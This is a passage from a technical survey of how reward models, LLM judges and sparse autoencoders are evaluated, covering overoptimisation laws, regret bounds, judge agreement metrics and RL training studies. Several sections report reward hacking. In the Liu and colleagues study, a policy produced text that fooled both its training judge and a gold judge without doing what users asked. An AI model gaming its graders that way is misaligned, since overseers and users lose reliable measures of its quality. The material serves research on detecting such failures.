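| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

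Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed gaps raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models even raised it faster than training directly on the ground truth reward did, as model two does in the three-answer example. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

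After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground truth reward. The correlation for accuracy was −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers and −0.28 on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, and this lowers the correlations for accuracy. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and reward gain varies with the reward models being compared. The experiment is good evidence that variance matters, but the negative correlations shouldn't be taken as typical.

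Their third theorem constructs two reward models and two groups of starting policies, where all the policies have the same average ground truth reward. The first reward model singles out a good answer that only the first group is at all likely to give, so it teaches that group quickly and the second arbitrarily slowly. The second reward model singles out a different good answer, with the opposite result. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore can't be right for every policy. This may partly explain why a mismatch in lineage did so much damage in RewardBench 2.

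The researchers tested this with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to 3 billion. The reward model that produced the largest ground truth gain varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on RewardBench but had the highest reward variance for every policy. Because high variance makes a policy learn faster even when it is learning the wrong thing, RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in its own reward without a matching rise in ground truth reward.

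All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The second and third also assume a separate logit for every possible answer, as in the three-answer example. A real language model shares parameters between answers, so training on one affects many others. In principle, the network's sensitivity to its parameters could grow during training and make up for low variance, but the experiments showed no sign of this.

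Reward variance takes little compute to measure. Without training anything, a developer can sample answers from the policy, score them with each candidate reward model and compare how widely the scores vary.

### Selecting for errors

A reward model that trains a policy quickly is useful only if it rewards the right behavior. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished several ways this happens, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied their categories to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

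*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the proxy reward $\hat X$ is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Choosing answers with a high proxy reward then means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x] = \hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

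If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain in the proxy is real.

If this were the only problem, accuracy would be an excellent metric. Under the same assumptions, and with each answer's noise independent of the others', a reward model with accuracy $a$ turns a share $\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$ of each proxy gain into true gain. This share is 21 per cent at 65 per cent accuracy, 50 per cent at 75, and 90 per cent at 90. Wen and colleagues also derived a link between accuracy and overoptimisation by assuming regressional Goodhart and normal distributions, but their reward models didn't follow it closely. Independent noise also can't explain why true reward sometimes falls during training, because in the formula true reward always rises with the proxy.

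*Extremal* Goodhart can explain a fall in answer quality. Longer answers may be better throughout the preference data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Training then pushes the policy to lengths the data never covered, where extra words make answers worse. *Causal* Goodhart involves a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can add length without adding information. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

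### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation could go before it did harm. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

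The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much true reward the policy gains in the first steps of optimisation, and $\beta$ is how quickly the reward model becomes misleading as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues attributed most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. They found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as reward models got larger.

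The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$, $N$ can go far past its best value before the gain disappears. If the best $N$ were 100, the formula predicts no gain at about 5 million answers per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e\approx2.7$ times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose its whole gain.

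Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. This is encouraging for component metrics, but all the proxies had the same architecture and were trained on labels from the same gold model, and reward models from different developers share much less. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment also does not measure any gap between those labels and what people want.

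Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' answers with human ones, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

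Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but hadn't found a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified model where the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

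where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further brings no benefit, because the data contain too little information to say where it should go. Developers should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The returns diminish quickly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

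Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$ accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best achievable gain. This rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the test is closer to best-of-N than to PPO.

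The theory explains why gains stop but not why true reward falls. Its ideal reward model gives each answer the average true reward that the data imply. On average, such a model doesn't overrate the policies it scores highly, so too much optimisation against it wastes effort but does no damage. True reward falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about answers that training makes more common.

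### Low average error and high regret

A very small error can cause that kind of damage. Researchers measure it as *regret*, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy. Wen and colleagues use a version for language models. It considers only policies within the same KL divergence of the starting policy, and divides the shortfall by the gap in true reward between the best and worst of those policies.

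Suppose a reward model correctly gives 0.5 to every answer except one, a terrible answer that deserves 0 but gets 1. The terrible answer appears once in a million answers, both in the test data and from the starting policy. The reward model's average error is therefore one millionth, and a benchmark of ordinary size is unlikely to reveal it. With no KL penalty, the policy that maximises the learned reward gives the terrible answer every time.

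A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the terrible answer by $e^{0.5/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the answer's probability rises to only about 0.00015, but with $\lambda=0.03$ it rises to about 0.95.

Low error guarantees low regret when the test data cover every possible answer well enough. If each answer has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in the data and the average absolute error is $\varepsilon$, then the error on any single answer is at most $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$, and the regret, or loss of true reward, is at most $2\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. This guarantee is useless for language models because $p_{\min}$ is far too small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible answers of 50 tokens, so the least likely of them has a probability of at most $10^{-250}$.

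Real training may never reach the worst case. In the three-answer example, the logit of an answer changes in proportion to the answer's probability, so a policy with separate logits would take an extremely long time to find a mistake on an answer with a one-in-a-million probability. The flatness that slows training with an accurate reward model can also protect the policy from a bad one, which fits Shang and colleagues' result about errors on answers the starting policy hardly ever gives. But real policies share parameters between answers. If the reward model overrates a habit such as using bullet points, the error affects many ordinary answers, and training on those can spread the habit to answers the policy has never given before.

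One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns about the answers the policy has started to give. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting a run into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout. New comparisons don't remove the loss from independent noise. Liu and colleagues describe two other approaches. One is to average several reward models, so that the policy is less able to exploit errors specific to any one of them. The other is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the estimate is uncertain.

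### Distances that limit regret

A better metric might compare the learned reward with the true one in a way that does limit regret. Subtracting one from the other won't work because the difference depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which policies are best, and two reward functions with tiny values can be almost equal even when opposite behaviours are optimal under them.

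Skalse, Motwani and colleagues solved this problem in *STARC* (2023) for tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, first removes differences between two reward functions that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as a bonus that a later penalty always cancels. It then divides each function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that halves this distance, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

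For a single prompt with no later steps, STARC subtracts the plain average from each list of rewards, scales each list to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two lists. In the three-answer example, model one is about 0.25 from the true reward and model two is 0.5 from it. Model one scores better under STARC and does eventually lead to the best answer, but STARC doesn't measure how long that would take.

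Model one orders every pair of answers correctly, but its STARC distance from the true reward isn't zero. Two reward functions have a STARC distance of zero only when they rank all policies the same way. This is a much stronger condition than ranking all answers the same way, because a policy can mix answers. A policy that always answers B has a true reward of 0.5, while one that answers A 98 per cent of the time and C 2 per cent of the time has a true reward of 0.02. Model one gives them average rewards of 0.01 and 0.02, so it ranks the far worse policy higher.

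Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance limits regret. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy (its total over all steps, with later steps counting for less). If a policy $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under the learned reward, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $R_1$ is the true reward function, $R_2$ is the learned one, $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the task. They also proved a matching result in the other direction: whenever the distance is large, some pair of policies has a large regret. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

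In tests on small random tasks with 32 states and 4 actions, the standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD. The distance was harder to measure for a simulated robot arm, because its positions and movements are continuous and the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two equivalent reward functions that should have been at distance 0. The estimates still ranked four alternative reward functions in the expected order. They are therefore accurate enough to rank reward functions, but not to certify one.

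STARC also requires knowing how actions lead to new situations, or at least being able to sample those transitions. That is easy for a chatbot giving a single answer, where no later situation matters. A much bigger obstacle is that the true reward function is unknown. Researchers can use a gold reward model as a stand-in, but they still have to use a sample of answers to estimate the distance, and a sample of ordinary size would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million answer.

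## Judge agreement, answer selection and training results

Developers use judges, as they use reward models, to pick the best of several answers and to supply the reward in training. They usually check a judge by measuring its agreement with reference labels, pooled over many prompts. But both uses require the judge to compare answers to the same prompt, and it can do this badly even when its pooled agreement is fairly high.

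### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

Some prompts get good answers from almost any model, and others get poor answers from all of them. A judge that can tell these prompts apart will give scores that correlate with the reference labels, even if it has little idea which answer to a given prompt is best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two abilities by splitting each score into an average for the prompt and a deviation from that average:

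$$S_{x,i}=\mu^S_x+\varepsilon^S_{x,i},\qquad O_{x,i}=\mu^O_x+\varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

Here $S_{x,i}$ is the judge's score for answer $i$ to prompt $x$, and $O_{x,i}$ is the reference label. The correlation between the prompt averages of $S$ and $O$ measures agreement about prompts. The correlation between the deviations from those averages, called the *within-prompt correlation*, measures agreement about answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection depends only on the deviations, because all candidates for a prompt share the same average.

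Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The reference labels were scores between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset. The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and these labels was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

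To measure the outcome, Landesberg used *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's picks achieve:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\bar O_{\text{judge}}-\bar O_{\text{random}}}{\bar O_{\text{best}}-\bar O_{\text{random}}}$$

The three terms are the average reference labels of the answers the judge picks, of answers picked at random, and of the best answer to each prompt. GPT-5's recovery was 21 per cent. It picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, while guessing would pick it 25 per cent of the time.

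The overall correlation was so much higher because most of the variation lay between prompts: 74 per cent for the judge's scores and 81 per cent for the reference labels. The overall correlation $r$ is a weighted sum of the two kinds of agreement:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;+\;r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}$$

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. Replacing each of GPT-5's scores with its average score for that prompt would make the judge useless for selection, since all the answers to a prompt would tie, but it would raise the overall correlation slightly, to about 0.48.

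### Ties and pairwise choices

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt got identical scores. Landesberg gives an example of how ties make answer selection worse. Four answers to a prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first, but if a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, the same as without a judge. The judge's scores can still correlate well with true quality overall if the score it gives all four is about right.

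A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell them apart. In a separate best-of-two test, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to pick the better answer in each of 7,000 pairs, instead of scoring each answer alone. Ties fell from 60 to 4 per cent, and recovery rose from 21 to 61 per cent. Among pairs that had tied under single scores despite having different reference labels, GPT-5 now nearly always chose one answer, with 78.5 per cent accuracy. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, but both methods used the same pairs.

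Pairwise judging did worse than scoring answers singly in two small tests with four answers per prompt, in which the judge compared every pair of answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, recovery was 12 per cent with pairwise judging and 26 per cent with single scoring. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 69 per cent and 80 per cent. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens. A developer who wants to switch to it therefore needs to test it with the number of candidates the system will use.

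*Calibration*, another common repair, adjusts a judge's scores to match the reference labels more closely. Landesberg calibrated five judges with methods that never reverse the order of two scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23 per cent on average, but recovery hardly changed, because these methods can't move a better answer above a worse one that the judge had preferred.

### Choosing a judge and trusting it

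Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does. Within-prompt correlation gives nearly the same order but places GPT-4.1-mini above Claude Sonnet 4. A developer choosing among these five could have relied on overall correlation, which is the usual score. Five judges are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that overall correlation is less misleading about which judge is better than about whether any of them is good enough.

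The within-prompt correlation isn't a reliable guide to the level of recovery either. It was 0.27 in the main experiment, with 21 per cent recovery; 0.30 on a set of mathematics problems with objectively right answers, with 30 per cent recovery; and 0.29 in a pilot where all four answers came from the same model, with 2 per cent recovery. The pilot's overall correlation was 0.70. Its recovery figure is very uncertain because it had only 24 prompts, but its set-up is the closest to ordinary best-of-N selection. Anyone with enough labels to compute a within-prompt correlation can use the same labels to compute recovery, which is the quantity they want to know.

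All these figures depend on which answers are tested. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer per prompt to the main experiment, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, although the judge was no better at choosing between good answers. The reference labels are also stand-ins for quality, so 100 per cent recovery would mean only that the judge picked the best available answers according to those labels.

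### What training takes from a judge

Landesberg trained no policies, but agreement about prompts also helps little in training. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt's answers from each answer's reward, which removes the judge's information about the prompt and leaves only the differences between answers. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the extreme case for a reward that combines a judge's score with a check on whether the answer works. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, it has no influence on how training ranks them. This is the problem of low reward variance again, now with a judge as the source of the reward.

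*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that closely matches the reference labels, answer by answer, also works well for training. The labels came from a *gold judge*, a stronger grader whose scores count as the truth in the experiment. This was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored each answer from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores to imitate the gold judge. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote out their thinking.

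Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 other examples, using Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones. They then used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

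| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge (alpha × 100) | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
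| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on shorter reasoning | 86.0 | In between |

In the runs marked as reward hacking, the training judge's scores kept rising while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Agreement barely predicted these results. Three judges had agreement scores of about 86, but the gold judge gave their policies a high, a low and a middling score. The 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table and still produced reward hacking. The results depended on how the judges were trained. Liu and colleagues trained the successful reasoning judges on the gold judge's full written reasoning as well as its scores. The less successful judges learned from scores alone or from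 shorter reasoning.

### When the gold judge fails too

The successful policies got high gold scores without learning to write better answers. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one of them, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters trained by the 4B reasoning judge. It consistently exploited the graders by producing text that didn't do what the user had asked but got a high score from a language model. The gold judge failed to detect this behaviour even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against it.

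The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with different prompts, where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and behind only OpenAI's o3 among the models Liu and colleagues listed. It scored 39.1 per cent on the hard prompts. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the hard prompts, again by exploiting the grader. Policies that started from Qwen models did not score as well on Arena-Hard.

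The outcome measure had therefore failed along with the component metric. Liu and colleagues measured agreement, ran a held-out test with a stronger grader and used an independent public benchmark. All three checks relied on language models, and none revealed the problem, which people found by reading the answers.

A high gold score in the table therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a judge had trained a more useful policy by the end of training. Some policies exploited mistakes that only the training judge made, and others exploited mistakes that the gold judge made too. The gold judge's reasoning may have been valuable for a similar reason. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn to make the same mistakes, and a policy that fools one would then fool the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that imitating scores alone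 wasn't enough.

An 8-billion-parameter policy has thus shown the kind of manipulation that Gao and colleagues warned about in 2022. When a gold judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, something has probably gone wrong, so experiments that report a fall are still informative. A rise in the gold judge's scores is weaker evidence of improvement, especially if the rise is sudden and nobody has read the answers to check it.

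Researchers can reduce the risk by giving the second judge a different question and checking its scores against people's. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models with a judge that predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be. Some of the users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how far each answer went along with these users, and the researchers checked its scores against those of three human annotators.

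In this arrangement, a policy that learned to flatter users would raise its reward but score poorly with the second judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge was also separate from the training judge, but the training judge had learned to apply the same standard, so neither was likely to catch what the other missed. Human checks are also limited, because they cover only the kinds of answers that people have rated, and further training can produce new kinds.

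### Ratings and true/false verdicts

The form of a judge's verdict can matter as well as its accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that grade medical and scientific answers with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. In one version the judge gave a true or false verdict on each criterion, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10. They used two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger gpt-oss-20b. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies.

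With the stronger judge, training with ratings produced a better policy than training with true/false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although the judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in all four settings tested. With the weaker judge, ratings raised measured accuracy in three of four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings mainly to fewer ties. True/false verdicts gave many answers in a GRPO group the same reward, and ratings separated some of them.

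The differences between the policies were small. With the stronger judge, the seven gains ranged from 0.005 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and five were no larger than 0.015. The standard deviation between repeated runs reached 0.028 in one case. The eight comparisons are also not independent, because Zhang and colleagues tested each trained policy on two sets of questions. In a further check with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better on three of four test sets, again by small margins.

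The fall in accuracy is even less certain, because the two accuracy figures measure different things. Zhang and colleagues used three language models to make the gold labels. For true/false verdicts, the label was the majority vote, and the judge's verdict was marked right or wrong. For ratings, the label was the models' average rating, and the judge's score fell in proportion to how far its rating was from that average. A judge that gave 8 when the average was 9 would score 0.9 on that criterion, while the same opinion expressed as "true" would probably score 1.

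This change of measure could produce the whole pattern. A strong judge makes few outright errors, so it loses more from small deviations than it gains from partial credit, while a weak judge makes many errors and so gains from partial credit. One of the three labelling models was also the final grader and belongs to the same family as the stronger training judge, so their biases may overlap.

In the same study's other two comparisons, the more accurate judges mostly trained better policies. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and they trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Judges that assessed all the criteria at once were less accurate in seven of eight settings than judges that assessed them one by one, and they trained the better policy in six of 16 comparisons.

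Ties don't explain all the results either. In medicine, with the stronger judge and the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, asking for a verdict with no explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 35 to 69 per cent. The share of groups in which every answer got the same reward, and which therefore provided no training signal, rose from 6 to 39 per cent. Fewer ties probably help, but the policy did about as well without explanations, scoring 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the judge gave an explanation before its verdict.

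Zhang and colleagues also used judges for best-of-N selection, where the results were more consistent. Across two policies, two judges and two domains, selection always improved on a single answer. On a 100-point scale, the average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40. These judges had access to the final grader's rubric, an advantage that a deployed judge often lacks.

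### Studies where the better judge trained the better policy

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judge that agreed more with GPT-4o's verdicts did train the better policy. One judge was a linear probe that used a 1.7-billion-parameter model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer met a criterion. The other was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote a yes-or-no verdict. The probe's agreement with GPT-4o, measured by macro-F1, was 0.835, and the larger judge's was 0.609. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on met and unmet criteria. Training with the probe raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while training with the larger judge raised it to 0.594.

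The probe had two advantages besides its higher agreement. It gave graded scores, so it would have produced fewer ties. It was also trained on labels from GPT-4o, which graded the finished policies, so any quirks of GPT-4o could have helped it. Even so, the judge with far lower agreement achieved 88 per cent of the probe's improvement.

*QUBRIC* (2026) found a similarly small effect when it varied only the training judge. A judge with 32 billion parameters was competitive with one of 235 billion and with a leading proprietary model. The proprietary judge rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it hit the length limit more often. A judge's general capability therefore poorly predicts how well it will train a policy with a rubric.

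Results are easier to trust when no language model judges the outcome. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on an Android phone. A program inspected the phone's state to check whether each task had succeeded. The reward came from either that program or one of three language-model judges.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Precision | Success on easier tasks | Success on all tasks |
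|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The results rank in the same order as accuracy. The program leads partly because it both supplied the reward and scored the outcome. Without it, three judges remain, two of them equally accurate. The results do support accuracy as a predictor, but that support comes only from one judge doing better than two others.

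Of the two judges with equal accuracy, the one with higher precision had the better result. Precision is the share of runs marked successful that were successful. It could matter in training because every false success rewards the agent for a failure. But the difference appears only when each agent is scored at its best point in training. At the end, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks. When Wang and colleagues used 30 versions of their judges to rank existing agents, precision had no correlation with how well a judge ranked them, while accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. The best metric for choosing a judge may therefore depend on whether the judge will compare finished agents or train new ones.

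*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines false successes in an experiment on school mathematics problems with known answers. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang rated each judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a correct solution higher than a wrong one. The smaller policy started at 33 per cent accuracy.

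| Judge for the 0.5B policy | AUC | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after training | Policy's true accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
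| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% |

Across these seven judges, AUC has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the policy's final accuracy. For the five judges that Wang used with the larger policy, ranking by AUC gives exactly the same order as ranking by final accuracy. The policies are small and each figure comes from 200 test problems, but the differences between the best and worst judges are far too large to be noise.

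However, AUC did predict the amount of damage. With the best judge, the smaller policy performed the same at the end of training as at the start, although the judge accepted more of its solutions. Many of the wrong solutions that judges accepted were fluent and nearly right. In one, every step was correct until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Across both policies, no judge produced an average gain of more than 4 percentage points at any stage of training. Wang then repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges had probably limited its gain. The smaller policy made no detectable gain, so even a perfect judge might not have helped it within 150 steps.

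## Sparse autoencoder reconstruction and the recovery of true features

Researchers evaluating a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rely heavily on how closely it reconstructs a model's activations, because they can't check it by reading a language model's answers, as they can with the grades from reward models and judges.

### From activation to latents and back

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the encoder and decoder of a standard SAE as

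$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation $h$ and measures how well the remainder matches each latent. ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a latent's direction, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the latents' values.

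The training loss includes an L1 penalty on latent use, $\alpha\|z\|_1$, which grows with the sum of the latents' values, so weak latents tend to go to zero. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) report that, as side effects, the values of active latents are too small and some latents stop responding to any input. Those latents then get no training signal, so they stay inactive.

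Newer designs use other sparsity rules. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct the activation from a small group of latents, and again from larger groups that contain the small one, which encourages the small group to cover general concepts.

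Researchers report *L0*, the average number of active latents per token, along with explained variance:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathbb{E}[h]\|_2^2}$$

This score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. Since more active latents usually allow a better reconstruction, researchers compare designs by training each at several values of L0 and plotting error against L0. They consider the design with the lower curve better. Gao and colleagues found that TopK did better than the standard ReLU design on this test, and that its advantage grew with the number of latents.

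The comparison assumes that a language model builds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, $h=\sum_j a_j f_j$. The directions $f_j$ are the model's true features, and there can be far more of them than dimensions, which is called *superposition*. If the assumption holds, an SAE that reconstructs the activation from equally few latents should need the same directions, because a wrong one would leave an error that the few others couldn't correct.

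### A perfect score that explains nothing

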